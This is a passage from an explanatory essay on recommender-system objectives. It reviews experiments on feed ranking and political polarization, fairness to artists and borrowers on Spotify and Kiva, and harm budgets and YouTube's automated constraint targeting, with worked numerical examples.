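| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
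| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |

*Add News* had the largest effect on polarization and the worst effect on people's experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often unpleasant and people may not welcome posts from accounts they don't follow. *Add News* also failed at its original purpose, since people who saw more news did not become better at telling true headlines from false ones.

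*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* performed best overall. It reduced polarization about as much as *Add News*, increased general trust, and did not make people's reported experience significantly worse. The version without penalties reduced polarization only about a third as much. This suggests that downranking hostile posts matters more than upranking considerate ones, but Stray and colleagues note that the difference could be due to chance.

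*Challenging Stereotypes* was meant to correct exaggerated beliefs about the other party. If anything, people in this group came to see the other party as more supportive of violence, although that result is significant only at the 10% level.

*Diverse Approval* had no significant effect on polarization, and it cut time on X by half a minute a day, about a sixth of the average. This is disappointing for supporters of bridging, but it is weak evidence against diverse approval as a principle. The margin of error for the effect on polarization runs from −0.046 to +0.024, so the ranking may have worked as well as the best one or not at all.

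The method also depended on GPT-4o-mini's predictions of approval, which the team did not systematically check against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats. A language model's predictions for an average Republican may reflect a stereotype. Community Notes and Facebook's comment ranking both used people's actual reactions. Facebook's increase in use came from reordering comments, whereas *Diverse Approval* changed only posts.

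Users may have spent less time on X because of how the ranking delivered its posts. It took them from a single pool for all users, while *Add News* matched stories to each person's feed. Until 7 November, two days after the election, the replacements could be up to five days old, a long time in the last weeks of a campaign. Replacing political posts doesn't always reduce time on X, since *Challenging Stereotypes* also replaced them and its users spent more time there.

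### What the changes would cost an operator

Stray and colleagues report that, across all five rankings together, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. They call the effects on engagement "small and sometimes positive" and conclude that economic trade-offs do not rule out healthier algorithms.

The effects are small in minutes, but participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the monitored browser. Time spent therefore fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by 11% on X. Facebook's managers are unlikely to consider a 7% loss small, because an increase of 0.69% in views was a large effect in the company's own comment test.

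Another problem is the unexplained, almost exact match between the pooled time figures and those for the two Jigsaw rankings combined. The match holds on all three platforms, although the Jigsaw analysis uses little more than half as many observations. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. This is only a rough check, because the rankings started on different dates, but it suggests that the reported gain on X describes the Jigsaw rankings better than it describes all five.

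In the separate results, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* raised time on X by 16%, and *Challenging Stereotypes* raised it by 12%. A system is on the Pareto frontier if it can't do better on one goal without doing worse on another. If X's feed had been on the frontier between society's interests and the company's, a ranking that reduced polarization should have also reduced use. Stray and colleagues infer that we can't assume every platform has reached that frontier, which is a reasonable reading for X in late 2024.

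X might not gain as much by adopting the ranking. The extension changed three platforms at once, so some of the extra time on X may have come from Facebook or Reddit. The losses on those two sites may also be overstated, because someone who disliked the new Facebook feed could switch to the phone app, which still had the old one, and the extension would record this as lost time. Time is also only a proxy for revenue, which the experiment did not measure.

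The Jigsaw ranking had close to zero effect on total time across the three platforms, whereas Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on social media. The Jigsaw ranking kept toxic posts in the feed but moved them below other posts. For an operator worried about losing users, demotion looks safer than removal.

### Would full deployment have larger effects?

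Stray and colleagues expect that a platform could reduce polarization by more than their extension did. Their best argument is that the extension changed only about ten minutes of use a day, while more than half of the participants said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media. A platform could also change the feed on phones, where people do most of their browsing. More exposure would probably have a larger effect, but the experiment can't show how much larger because it did not compare different amounts.

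They also expect network effects. In related experiments, people who are less polarized like and share less polarizing material, so if everyone on a platform had the new ranking, people would also see less polarizing posts from their friends. The extension could not produce this effect because it changed only participants' feeds, and almost everyone they followed still had the ordinary one.

The argument about creators is less certain. If a major platform rewarded constructive posts, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write them. But Facebook's 2018 change suggests they would respond to the formula rather than the intention behind it. Nobody in the experiment was writing posts to score well on Jigsaw's classifiers. On a real platform, people would soon learn which phrases score well for compassion, and they might open a scapegoating post with a moving personal story.

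The classifiers may not withstand this. The team planned to reward nuance but dropped the nuance classifier because it mostly measured comment length. A flaw like this adds noise in an experiment, but on a platform where millions of people compete for attention, it would fill the feed with long comments.

Attrition probably did not create the difference between the treatment and control groups, because people dropped out of both at almost the same rate. But it does make the results harder to generalize. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, and the results on attitudes depend on the roughly 5,000 people (53% of the sample) who answered at least one of the two later surveys. Fewer than 4% of the people screened ended up in the sample to begin with. Those who did had agreed to let researchers record their feeds for about $10, and 62% of them leaned Democratic.

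The effects may not depend on X alone, even though X is the platform most associated with politics. Among people who had not used X before the experiment, the reduction in polarization was 0.015 standard deviations and not significant. Also including people who used X for up to five minutes a week, the reduction was 0.027 and significant. The two results are compatible because the estimate for the smaller group is less precise.

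Stray and colleagues also suspect that the effects they measured are lasting, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a ranking change in about three months. Most groups had used the new feeds for roughly that long by the last survey. This is good evidence against a brief novelty effect, but not evidence that the benefit would last for years.

### Earlier experiments on polarization

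Academics working with Meta ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. They gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and showed others less from sources that shared their politics. They also removed political ads. According to Stray and colleagues, these experiments found no effect on polarization or other political attitudes, despite large changes to the feed. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms.

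One likely reason is that none of these changes selected posts for their likely effect on how supporters of opposing parties feel about each other. A chronological feed shows whatever a user's friends and chosen accounts post, including insults, and removing reshares takes away useful posts along with hostile ones.

Jia, Lam and colleagues proposed doing this in 2023 with "societal objective functions", which put a measure of a social outcome, such as support for democracy, directly into the ranking formula. A simple version would subtract a penalty for antidemocratic posts from predicted engagement, like the harm penalty in the first section. Jia and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated platform. Stray and colleagues consider the evidence from such simulations inconclusive and doubt that it carries over to real feeds.

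Piccardi and colleagues then ran a similar test on the real X, published in *Science* in 2025. Their browser extension moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity up or down the feed. Stray and colleagues report that the gap in warmth between the parties changed by 2.1 points after ten days. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Levy in which asking people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side narrowed the gap by 0.96 points.

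These two results and the 1.5 points from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are similar, although the methods and durations differ. Together they make a small but real effect more credible than any one study would. Other ways of reducing polarization have a larger immediate effect, averaging 5.4 points in a recent review, but most of them are single sessions. The review raised serious doubts about whether their benefits last and whether anyone could offer them to a whole population, whereas an operator can change a feed for all users and keep the change in place.

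### What X's ordinary algorithm does

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for Meta's null results. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned X users in the US to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had to switch the algorithm on and others had to switch it off. The main analysis covers 4,965 people.

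Switching the algorithmic feed on shifted people's political opinions to the right. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25% of those who moved to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Of those who moved, 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in either direction.

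The accounts people follow seem to explain this result. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists, and some users began to follow conservative activists. When people turn the algorithm off, they still follow the accounts they found through it, so much of the same material stays in their feeds. If Facebook works the same way, an experiment that turns off the algorithm for long-standing users will miss much of its earlier effect on them.

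This account is plausible, but the people who switched the algorithm on for the experiment were unusual, because only 24% of participants had chosen the chronological feed beforehand. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar differences, but acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization, but the study may have been too small to find an effect like the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Switching the algorithm on had an estimated effect of −0.004 standard deviations on a measure combining partisanship and affective polarization, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.035.

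The results also indicate that a ranking can change people's policy views without changing how they feel about the two parties. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not include policy views among its outcomes, so its analysis would have missed such a change. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* both put new political material into people's feeds, which could have shifted opinion on immigration or abortion.

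X's algorithm also reduced the share of posts from news outlets from 27% in the chronological feed to 11%. On X, *Add News* was therefore partly restoring news that the algorithm had removed.

### What people do and what they say they value

Most of these experiments measure how a feed affects relations between the two parties. Related studies test whether engagement-based ranking gives users what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side, which users said made them feel worse.

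Milli and colleagues added an exploratory analysis of an obvious alternative, ranking posts by what people say they want to see, because they found no earlier research that had measured its effect on outcomes such as partisan hostility. This approach might not help, since people could still choose hostile posts after thinking about it.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's feeds with their values instead of their opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024, 715 X users in the US completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance, humility and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from their For You feeds and from the accounts they followed, and the researchers scored the posts on the same values.

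Posts from accounts that people followed reflected their stated values. But the more a post conflicted with a user's values, the more likely X's algorithm was to amplify it, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Users mostly liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but they often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from likes. Replies made up only 6.8% of all interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

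X's published code weights replies heavily, which supports this explanation. The study is observational, though, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. The researchers write in Stuff that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, which they attribute to Democrats' stronger objections to the posts they reply to. Epstein also told 404 Media that X may simply have more right-wing material.

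Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, partly confirmed the finding in August 2026. He said the model that predicts replies had contributed most to rage bait (posts designed to anger people). He also said that a month earlier the company had multiplied that model's influence by 15 for posts by friends, which cut rage bait by an order of magnitude. The article gives no data to support this figure. The change resembles the closeness multiplier in Facebook's 2018 formula.

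Epstein's team has built an extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values. This could improve the feed for the user, but it still counts only the user's interests. Other people benefit only to the extent that the user's values include them, and a user who puts dominance above tolerance would get a feed that reflects that. Epstein calls a world in which people see only posts that agree with their values "very scary". His colleague Michael Bernstein wants feeds to balance confrontation and agreement, and the team suggests a form of bridging in which algorithms would search for values people share across a divide.

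## Streaming and lending platforms: counting artists, sellers and borrowers

Ranking a feed by its reader's values still leaves out the people who supply its content. Artists on a music service, sellers on a marketplace and borrowers on a lending site get income or funding only if the recommender shows their items to someone. Multi-stakeholder recommendation includes these providers' interests in the objective, or at least in the evaluation.

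### How ranking by relevance concentrates exposure

Popularity bias is the tendency of a recommender to show popular items more often than their popularity justifies. It can start from a small difference in predicted relevance. Suppose a service predicts that each of 1,000 listeners has a 51% chance of enjoying a star's new song and a 50% chance of enjoying a newcomer's. If it can recommend only one song to each listener, all 1,000 get the star's. The service then trains on those plays and has no new data about the newcomer.

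Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mansoury (2020), in *Unfair Exposure of Artists in Music Recommendation*, measured this effect using listening records from Last.fm, a music site. They divided about 353,000 artists into three groups by popularity. The 389 mainstream artists had more than 30% of all plays, although they made up only about 0.1% of the total. (The paper prints "less than 0.01%", but its own group sizes give 0.11%.) For each group, they compared the average popularity of its artists in the data and in the recommendations:

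change = (average in recommendations − average in data) / average in data

A group whose average falls by half scores −0.5. Every algorithm they tried except random selection over-promoted the mainstream group and under-promoted the other two. They call this amplification unfair, but not the inequality already in the data, because listeners may like the stars more.

These were textbook algorithms run on past data, so the results don't show how strong the bias is on any commercial service. A literature review published by the UK government also cautiously describes popularity bias in music recommenders as "a supposed tendency".

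Listeners with niche tastes suffer most from popularity bias, so reducing it can help them as well as lesser-known artists. In his doctoral thesis, *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020), Abdollahpouri tested several remedies on Last.fm data and on film ratings. One of them matches the mix of popular and obscure items in a list to the mix in the user's history. Someone whose past listening was 60% mainstream would get about six mainstream songs out of ten. In these offline tests, the method benefited both users and suppliers. However, it only corrects a list that is more skewed towards popular items than the user's history. If an earlier recommender had already steered someone towards popular artists, their history would reflect that, and so would the new list.

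### How much exposure is fair

*Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) defines provider fairness as an equal chance of exposure for every provider. Abdollahpouri and colleagues instead compare an artist's exposure with her potential audience. If her songs would suit 500 listeners and the system recommends them to only 200, it treats her unfairly. The potential audience seems the better standard, because equal chances would give an artist nobody enjoys as much exposure as anyone else. But it is much harder to estimate, especially for artists few people have heard.

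An operator can add exposure to the objective when it trains the model. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of such methods, describes one called DELTR, which minimizes

loss = ranking error + γ × max(0, E₀ − E₁)²

E₀ and E₁ are the average exposures of an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. An item's exposure is its chance of appearing in the top position, multiplied by the importance of that position to users. The weight γ sets how much accuracy the operator will give up for a smaller gap. There is no penalty if the disadvantaged group gets more exposure than the advantaged group. Because the gap is squared, halving it removes three-quarters of the penalty, so the method prioritizes reducing large gaps.

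Alternatively, the operator can leave the model unchanged and rearrange its output, as in Abdollahpouri's method. According to *Fairness in Ranking*, training with a penalty gives better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, but it makes the effect of the fairness term harder to see.

### What fairness to artists would cost Spotify's listeners

*Towards a Fair Marketplace* (Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues, 2018) examined this trade-off at Spotify, where the system had to choose a set of tracks for each user. According to *Fairness in Ranking*, the data covered 400,000 users, 49,000 artists and 5,000 sets.

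Their measure of relevance is how closely a set matches the user's tastes. For fairness, they sorted artists into bins by popularity and rewarded sets that draw on many bins:

fairness of a set = √n₁ + √n₂ + √n₃ + …

where n₁ is the number of artists in the set from the first bin, and so on. Four artists from one bin score √4 = 2, while one artist from each of four bins scores 4. The formula rewards variety in the set, but it takes no account of which artists benefit. If the same obscure singer appeared in every set, she would raise the score each time, and thousands of others like her would gain nothing.

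Spotify could combine the two measures in several ways. It could maximize a weighted sum, β × relevance + (1 − β) × fairness. It could choose the fairest set among those with a relevance of at least 0.7. Or it could personalize the balance, giving more varied sets to people who tend to like them. Mehrotra and Carterette (2020), in *KDD 2020 Marketplace Tutorial Rishabh Part 4*, list the results, with fairness under the name "diversity":

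| Policy | Loss in diversity | Loss in relevance | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 69.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Diversity only | 0 | 57.7% | −32.2% |
| Weighted sum (β = 0.7) | 42.7% | 9.8% | −10.2% |
| Relevance of at least 0.7 | 51.7% | 7.8% | +4.4% |
| Personalized balance | 15% | 21.2% | +12.1% |

Ignoring relevance lowers listener satisfaction by almost a third. The weighted sum and the relevance floor reduce relevance by similar amounts, but only the weighted sum makes listeners less satisfied. A likely reason is that the floor rules out the worst matches, while the weighted sum can still select them if they add enough diversity.

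The personalized policy is the most surprising because it raises satisfaction by 12.1% despite giving up a fifth of predicted relevance. This suggests that predicted relevance was a poor proxy for what some listeners enjoyed. If the estimate is right, Spotify could have helped both lesser-known artists and its listeners. But the artists would get extra exposure mainly from people who already like variety, which is less useful to a newcomer whose natural audience listens mostly to hits.

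The satisfaction figures come from logged data, not a live test. Counterfactual evaluation typically uses occasions when the old system happened to show what a new policy would have chosen, and gives more weight to those the old system was less likely to produce. This is a reasonable way to predict the immediate response to a set of tracks, but it can't predict how listeners would react to months of the new policy or whether more artists would earn a living.

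### Balancing more than two objectives

Mehrotra, Niannan Xue and Mounia Lalmas later developed a method for balancing any number of objectives, which *KDD 2020 Marketplace Tutorial Rishabh Part 3* (2020), by Mehrotra and Carterette, explains. It is a bandit algorithm, meaning that it learns by trying options and sees the result only for the option it tried. It combines the objectives with a generalized Gini function, which sorts the results from worst to best and gives the worst one the most weight:

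score = w₁ × lowest + w₂ × second lowest + …, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ …

Equal weights give an ordinary total, and putting all the weight on w₁, which multiplies the lowest score, gives the worst-off rule from the three-post example. Suppose w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. If playlist A scores 0.8 for listener enjoyment and 0.2 for artist exposure, its combined score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If playlist B scores 0.5 and 0.4, its combined score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, so it ranks higher than A even though its unweighted total is lower (0.9 compared with 1.0).

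The algorithm assigns probabilities to playlists instead of choosing a single best one, because a mixture can score higher. Suppose playlist C is the reverse of A, with 0.2 for enjoyment and 0.8 for exposure. A and C each score 0.6 alone, but showing each half the time gives an average of 0.5 on both objectives, for a score of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The averages don't show that some listeners would get a playlist chosen mostly for the artists.

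In each round, the algorithm uses the features of the situation to predict each option's result on every objective. It then picks an option at random according to its current probabilities, observes the result and updates its estimates.

The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated data and Spotify data. With four objectives based on listeners' behaviour, including clicks and streaming time, it did better on each one than a model that optimized that objective directly. When they added exposure by artists' gender as an objective, exposure improved significantly with no loss in the listener metrics. The slides give no figures for either result, so it is unclear how much exposure changed. Naively combining the objectives did not work, according to the slides.

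*Mostra* (Bugliarello, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) extended this research to ordering the tracks in a session. The system balances four objectives (listener satisfaction, discovery, artist exposure and "boost", which serves the platform) and builds the list with a search that can change the balance. The data came from 10 million users over seven days, according to the *Mostra* slides. As in 2018, the effects on listeners were counterfactual estimates.

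The evidence from live services is narrower. Mehrotra (2021), in *Algorithmic Balancing of Familiarity, Similarity, & Discovery in Music Recommendations*, ran A/B tests on two Spotify products and found that optimizing for discovery helped surface less popular artists. These tests support the claim that a ranking can widen exposure on a real service better than any offline estimate could. But discovery is a goal for listeners, who get to hear unfamiliar music, so the artists benefited only as a side effect.

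### Competing borrowers on Kiva

Kiva is a nonprofit site where people lend small sums, starting at $25, to borrowers around the world. Kiva recommends loans to lenders, and the borrowers are the providers. Someone who funds one loan has less money for others, so extra exposure for one borrower is partly a loss for the rest. Kiva could favour regions that lenders neglect, certain kinds of business, or large loans that take a long time to fill. Each choice is plausibly fair, but they can conflict.

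Burke, Amanda Aird, Nicholas Mattei and others have treated this as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to turn conflicting preferences into one decision. In their design, a software agent represents each fairness concern. When a lender opens the site, the system selects agents based on how badly their concerns have fared in recent lists and how open the lender seems to be to each concern. The selected agents then rank the loans, and a voting rule combines their rankings with the recommender's own.

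For example, suppose the recommender ranks a weaver in Peru first, then a farmer in Kenya, then a baker in Yemen. The agent for neglected regions ranks the farmer first, then the baker, then the weaver. A Borda count that gives 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place puts the farmer on top with 3 points, followed by the weaver with 2 and the baker with 1. If the recommender's vote counts three times, the weaver wins by 6 points to the farmer's 5.

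This improves on a fixed weighted sum because a concern gets more influence when the site has neglected it and less when the site has served it well. Not every list has to be fair to everyone, as long as the lists are fair over time. This suits Kiva, where a lender who cares only about Kenya might ignore a list full of borrowers from other countries.

However, the voting method does not determine which agents should have a vote. Agents with overlapping aims, such as one for African borrowers and one for farmers, could both support the Kenyan farmer and give her more influence than anyone intended. The published tests of the design were simulations, so they show that it can balance several concerns, but not that more borrowers get their loans.

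### Keeping a niche provider on the platform

The risk that providers will leave matters even if a ranker's only objective is to serve users. In *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020) modeled this risk by giving each provider a viability threshold, the smallest audience that makes it worth staying.

Suppose a woman who makes videos about restoring old clocks will leave a platform unless she gets ten viewers per period. Eight people value her videos at 9 and their next choice at 5. Two others slightly prefer something else and lose 1 each if they are sent to her videos instead. A ranker that gives everyone their favourite sends her only eight viewers, so she leaves, and her fans get 5 instead of 9 from then on. If the ranker also sends her the other two viewers, she stays. Compared with her leaving, her fans together gain 8 × 4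 = 32 in every later period and the other two lose 2, for a net gain of 30.

The short-sighted ranker is ahead by 2 in the first period, because one creator's fans still have her videos, but it is behind by 28 by the end of the second. A ranker that optimises only the next recommendation does not account for this later loss, because everyone's favourite is the best choice at that moment.

An ordinary A/B test could also miss the benefit. Suppose the operator tries the new policy on half of its users, including four of the fans and one of the other two viewers. The clock restorer gets five viewers from this half and four from the control group. That total of nine is one fewer than she needs, so she leaves. The fans in both groups lose equally, and the groups differ only because the viewer the policy redirected is slightly worse off. The policy would therefore look harmful in the test even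 though it works well at full scale. A fairer test would have to apply the policy in some whole markets and not in others, using markets such as countries with little audience in common.

Mladenov and colleagues write the general problem as a constrained matching:

maximize the total utility of users, subject to: expected audience of c ≥ ν(c) for every provider c that the system uses

Here ν(c) is the threshold of provider c. The ranker may drop a provider, but it may not match users to one who will leave. Choosing the best set of providers is computationally hard, but once the set is fixed, matching users to it is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. In practice, the researchers solve a version that allows providers to be partly in the set, then round the answer.

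They tested this only in simulations. When a few topics were popular and the rest were niche, ranking by immediate relevance kept an average of 34.4 providers, whereas constrained matching kept 42. Average welfare, measured on a scale where the maximum is zero, improved from −5.68 to −3.40. The advantage was smaller when interests were spread evenly. Constrained matching also kept more providers and raised average utility in simulations built from real film ratings and Twitter follower data.

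The gain leaves some users worse off, including some of the best-served. In one of their small examples, the best policy raises total welfare by a tiny amount, ε, while lowering one user's welfare by 8ε. The operator can limit these losses by penalising the largest individual loss. They are also smaller when each extra recommendation matters less to a user than the one before, because someone who has already heard nine favourite songs barely minds if the tenth is a second choice.

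The model assumes that the platform knows every threshold and that providers only stay or leave. Real providers could exaggerate their thresholds. If the clock restorer claimed to need 20 viewers, the ranker would have to redirect 12 people instead of two. Keeping her would still be worthwhile at a loss of 1 per person redirected, so she would have an incentive to exaggerate.

### Whether the objective is still the principal's

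A critic could object that operators count providers only when losing them would cost money, as with the hotel-booking site. On this view, a provider term in the formula is just the principal's reward calculated over a longer period.

*Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* notes that marketplaces historically optimized for consumers, and that providers' satisfaction got attention as competition between platforms increased. Abdollahpouri and colleagues argue for studying effects on artists partly because platforms need to sustain their business. Mehrotra and Carterette's slides list exposure by gender, too, as a "business objective".

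Constrained matching gives a clean test because its objective does not include the provider's own welfare. Suppose the fans of the clock videos valued their next choice at 8.8 instead of 5. Keeping her would then gain them only 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, while the other viewers would lose 2, so the optimal policy would drop her even if she lost her livelihood. Mladenov and colleagues openly justify fairness to providers by the welfare of users. The method protects providers who are hard to replace, which many artists in a catalogue of millions of songs are not.

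The objection is therefore right about the method and probably about most commercial motives, but the change can still do some good. A ranker optimized for longer-term results can keep someone in business who would not survive under one optimized for the short term. Kiva is a charity that exists to help borrowers, so their welfare is already among its goals and the objection applies to it less.

Operators have less reason to avoid harming providers who can't easily leave or who compete with them. *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (Haupt, 2026) shows an Amazon search for "usb c stick" from July 2025, in which Amazon itself sold the first and most expensive of the top three offers. A single search proves little, since the offer may have been better in other ways, but it illustrates the conflict of interest. The EU's Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms from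 favouring their own offers in rankings, and Haupt interprets this ban as a fairness rule for sellers. Such a rule protects sellers whether or not the platform would lose money if they left. Haupt adds that AI shopping agents could favour some sellers before ranking any offers, when they choose which merchants to consider and which pages to open.

It is unclear how far operators have gone in balancing stakeholders' interests since the Spotify papers. Burke and colleagues wrote in 2025 that considering several stakeholders is standard industry practice. *Fairness & Transparency in Music Recommender Systems* (2025), a review by the music technology company Music Tomorrow, describes a major disconnect between academic work on fairness and what the industry builds. Both can be true if companies balance interests with their own unpublished formulas. Spotify says in *Responsibly Balancing What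 Goes Into Your Personalized Recommendations* that it aims for relevance, diverse listening and opportunities for artists to be discovered, but an artist can't tell from such a general aim how much weight she gets.

Secrecy also makes people suspicious. One person interviewed by Fair MusE, a research project on fairness in music, said that streaming had "brought back Payola", the practice of paying radio stations to play a record. Outsiders can't tell from a list of recommended songs whether a track is there to benefit the listener, the artist or the platform.

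### Who is still missing

All these methods require someone to choose which parties to count and to measure how the system affects them. Burke and colleagues propose starting with what each party values, turning those values into goals, and then choosing measures. An operator could use these measures to audit a system without adding them to its objective. This would be a sensible first step for Spotify or Kiva, because it would reveal a harm before anyone had to agree on how much weight to give it.

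Researchers usually choose fairness metrics without consulting the people the metrics are supposed to protect. Burke and colleagues cite research in which practitioners said they had little leeway to consult widely, even when they thought it would help. An artist might have told Spotify's researchers that she cared more about steady income or reaching listeners near her next concert than about the number of popularity bins in a playlist.

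Another obstacle is that typical research datasets contain little or nothing about anyone except the people who receive recommendations. A researcher can count how often a song appears but can't tell what its singer earned. Songwriters are even harder to study because the recording carries someone else's name. On a site that recommends children's books to teachers, the children who have to read the books leave no ratings.

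These methods also leave out providers who never got started. Comparing recommendations with past plays can't detect harm to a musician who has no plays, and constrained matching can't retain a provider who never joined. On Kiva, the agents can represent only borrowers whose loans are already on the site.

Publishing better measures would help outsiders check these systems, but providers could also learn from them what to aim for. Burke and colleagues point to the history of search engine spam and consider it an open question how a platform can share results with providers without helping them game the ranking.

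## YouTube's guardrails and other limits on harm inside the optimization

Constrained matching protects a niche provider by guaranteeing her a minimum audience. A harm budget uses the same mathematics to set a maximum for harm. Large video platforms already use limits of this general kind, but the ones they have described publicly apply to their own secondary metrics.

### The price of harm

Let r be the reward from showing an item and h the harm it does. A policy is a rule for choosing items, which may involve chance. With a budget of b, the problem is

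maximize E[r] subject to E[h] ≤ b

where E[ ] is the average over everything the policy shows. The usual method moves the limit into the score, which gives a formula called the Lagrangian:

L = E[r] − λ × (E[h] − b)

The multiplier λ is the amount of reward needed to offset each extra unit of harm. If λ is too low, the policy with the highest L exceeds the harm budget, and if λ is too high, that policy gives up reward to avoid more harm than the budget requires.

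Suppose a feed has two items. X brings engagement of 1.0 and harm of 0.04 each time it appears, Y brings 0.8 and 0.01, and average harm may not exceed a budget of 0.02 per impression. Showing only X would exceed the budget, but the feed can show X some of the time because Y alone uses only half of it. If X appears a fraction p of the time, the average harm is 0.04p + 0.01(1 − p), which reaches 0.02 when p is one third. Average engagement is then 1/3 × 1.0 + 2/3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.867, the most the feed can get within the budget.

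Replacing Y with X gains 0.2 of engagement and adds 0.03 of harm, so the multiplier is 0.2/0.03 = 6.67. Each item is worth 0.733 after subtracting 6.67 times its harm, so a mixture does as well as either item alone. The multiplier also measures how much engagement falls as the harm budget b is tightened. Lowering b from 0.02 to 0.017 would reduce engagement by 0.003 × 6.67 = 0.02.

With a budget of 0.05, the feed could show X every time, and the multiplier would be zero because the limit would not affect the choice. No mixture of the two items would meet a budget below 0.01.

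### Why a fixed penalty drifts

A designer can either fix the harm penalty λ and accept whatever amount of harm results, or set a harm budget and let λ adjust to meet it. The two approaches give the same ranking if the fixed λ equals the budget's multiplier. With only two items, the match has to be exact, since a penalty of 6 fills the feed with X and a penalty of 7 fills it with Y. At 6.67 the items tie, and a separate rule has to divide the feed between them in the right proportion. A real catalogue has many items with different ratios of engagement to harm, so average harm changes more gradually with λ, and some fixed penalty will bring it close to the budget.

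It won't necessarily stay there. If engineers improve the feed's targeting and X's engagement rises to 1.1, the multiplier has to rise to 0.3/0.03 = 10. At the old multiplier of 6.67, X is now worth 0.833 and Y still 0.733, so the feed shows only X and harm doubles, even though nobody has changed the penalty. A change of units can have the same effect. If a new model doubles all its engagement scores, an unchanged penalty counts for half as much.

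One remedy is to let the price respond to measured harm. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback*, raise the multiplier when a policy breaks its limit and lower it otherwise. In simplified form:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step × (measured harm − b))

Suppose the step is 50 and the multiplier on harm starts at 6.5. The two-item feed shows X, harm is 0.04, and the multiplier rises to 7.5. The feed then switches to Y, and the multiplier falls to 7 and then to 6.5, at which point X returns. X therefore appears in one round out of three, which is the best mixture, and the software reaches it without anyone calculating the correct multiplier in advance.

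Zhang and colleagues used the method in an experimental shopping system where people describe in words what is wrong with each item. They counted a recommendation as harmful if a trained classifier judged that it contradicted something the shopper had already said. This limit serves the shopper, who is the principal, but the same mathematics works for limits that serve other people.

### How YouTube keeps its metrics above a floor

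YouTube's engineers faced the drift problem each time they ran an experiment. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *ACT* that adding a feature to a model or changing its architecture can push a seemingly unrelated metric below its required level. Engineers could correct the weights by hand, but they would have to do it again for every experiment, so the team at Google built Automated Constraint Targeting (ACT) to find the corrections automatically.

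ACT gives each secondary metric S a floor ε and a weight w in the ranking formula, then solves

minimize w₁² + w₂² + … subject to S₁ ≥ ε₁, S₂ ≥ ε₂, …

The main metric does not appear in this formula. The reasoning seems to be that the ranking with all weights at zero is already the best for the main metric, so the smallest correction that meets the floors should lower that metric the least. If a metric is above its floor without a correction, its weight is zero, just as the multiplier is zero when a budget doesn't bind.

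To choose weights, ACT has to predict how each candidate weight would change what people watch. Ordinary logs are a poor guide because they record reactions only to videos the existing ranking chose. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube therefore picks two candidate videos at random and shows them in prominent positions. For each candidate weight, ACT later works out which video in each pair would have scored higher and averages the metric over the higher-scoring videos.

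The table shows the method on five invented pairs of videos. In each pair, one video has a desired property, and the method adds the weight w to that video's score. The floor requires at least 40% of winners to have the property.

| Pair | Score without the property | Score with it | Winner at w = 0 | Winner at w = 0.2 | Winner at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Without | Without | With |
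| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | With | With | With |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Without | With | With |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Without | Without | Without |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Without | Without | Without |
| Share with the property | | | 20% | 40% | 60% |

ACT would choose 0.2, the smallest weight on the grid that meets the floor.

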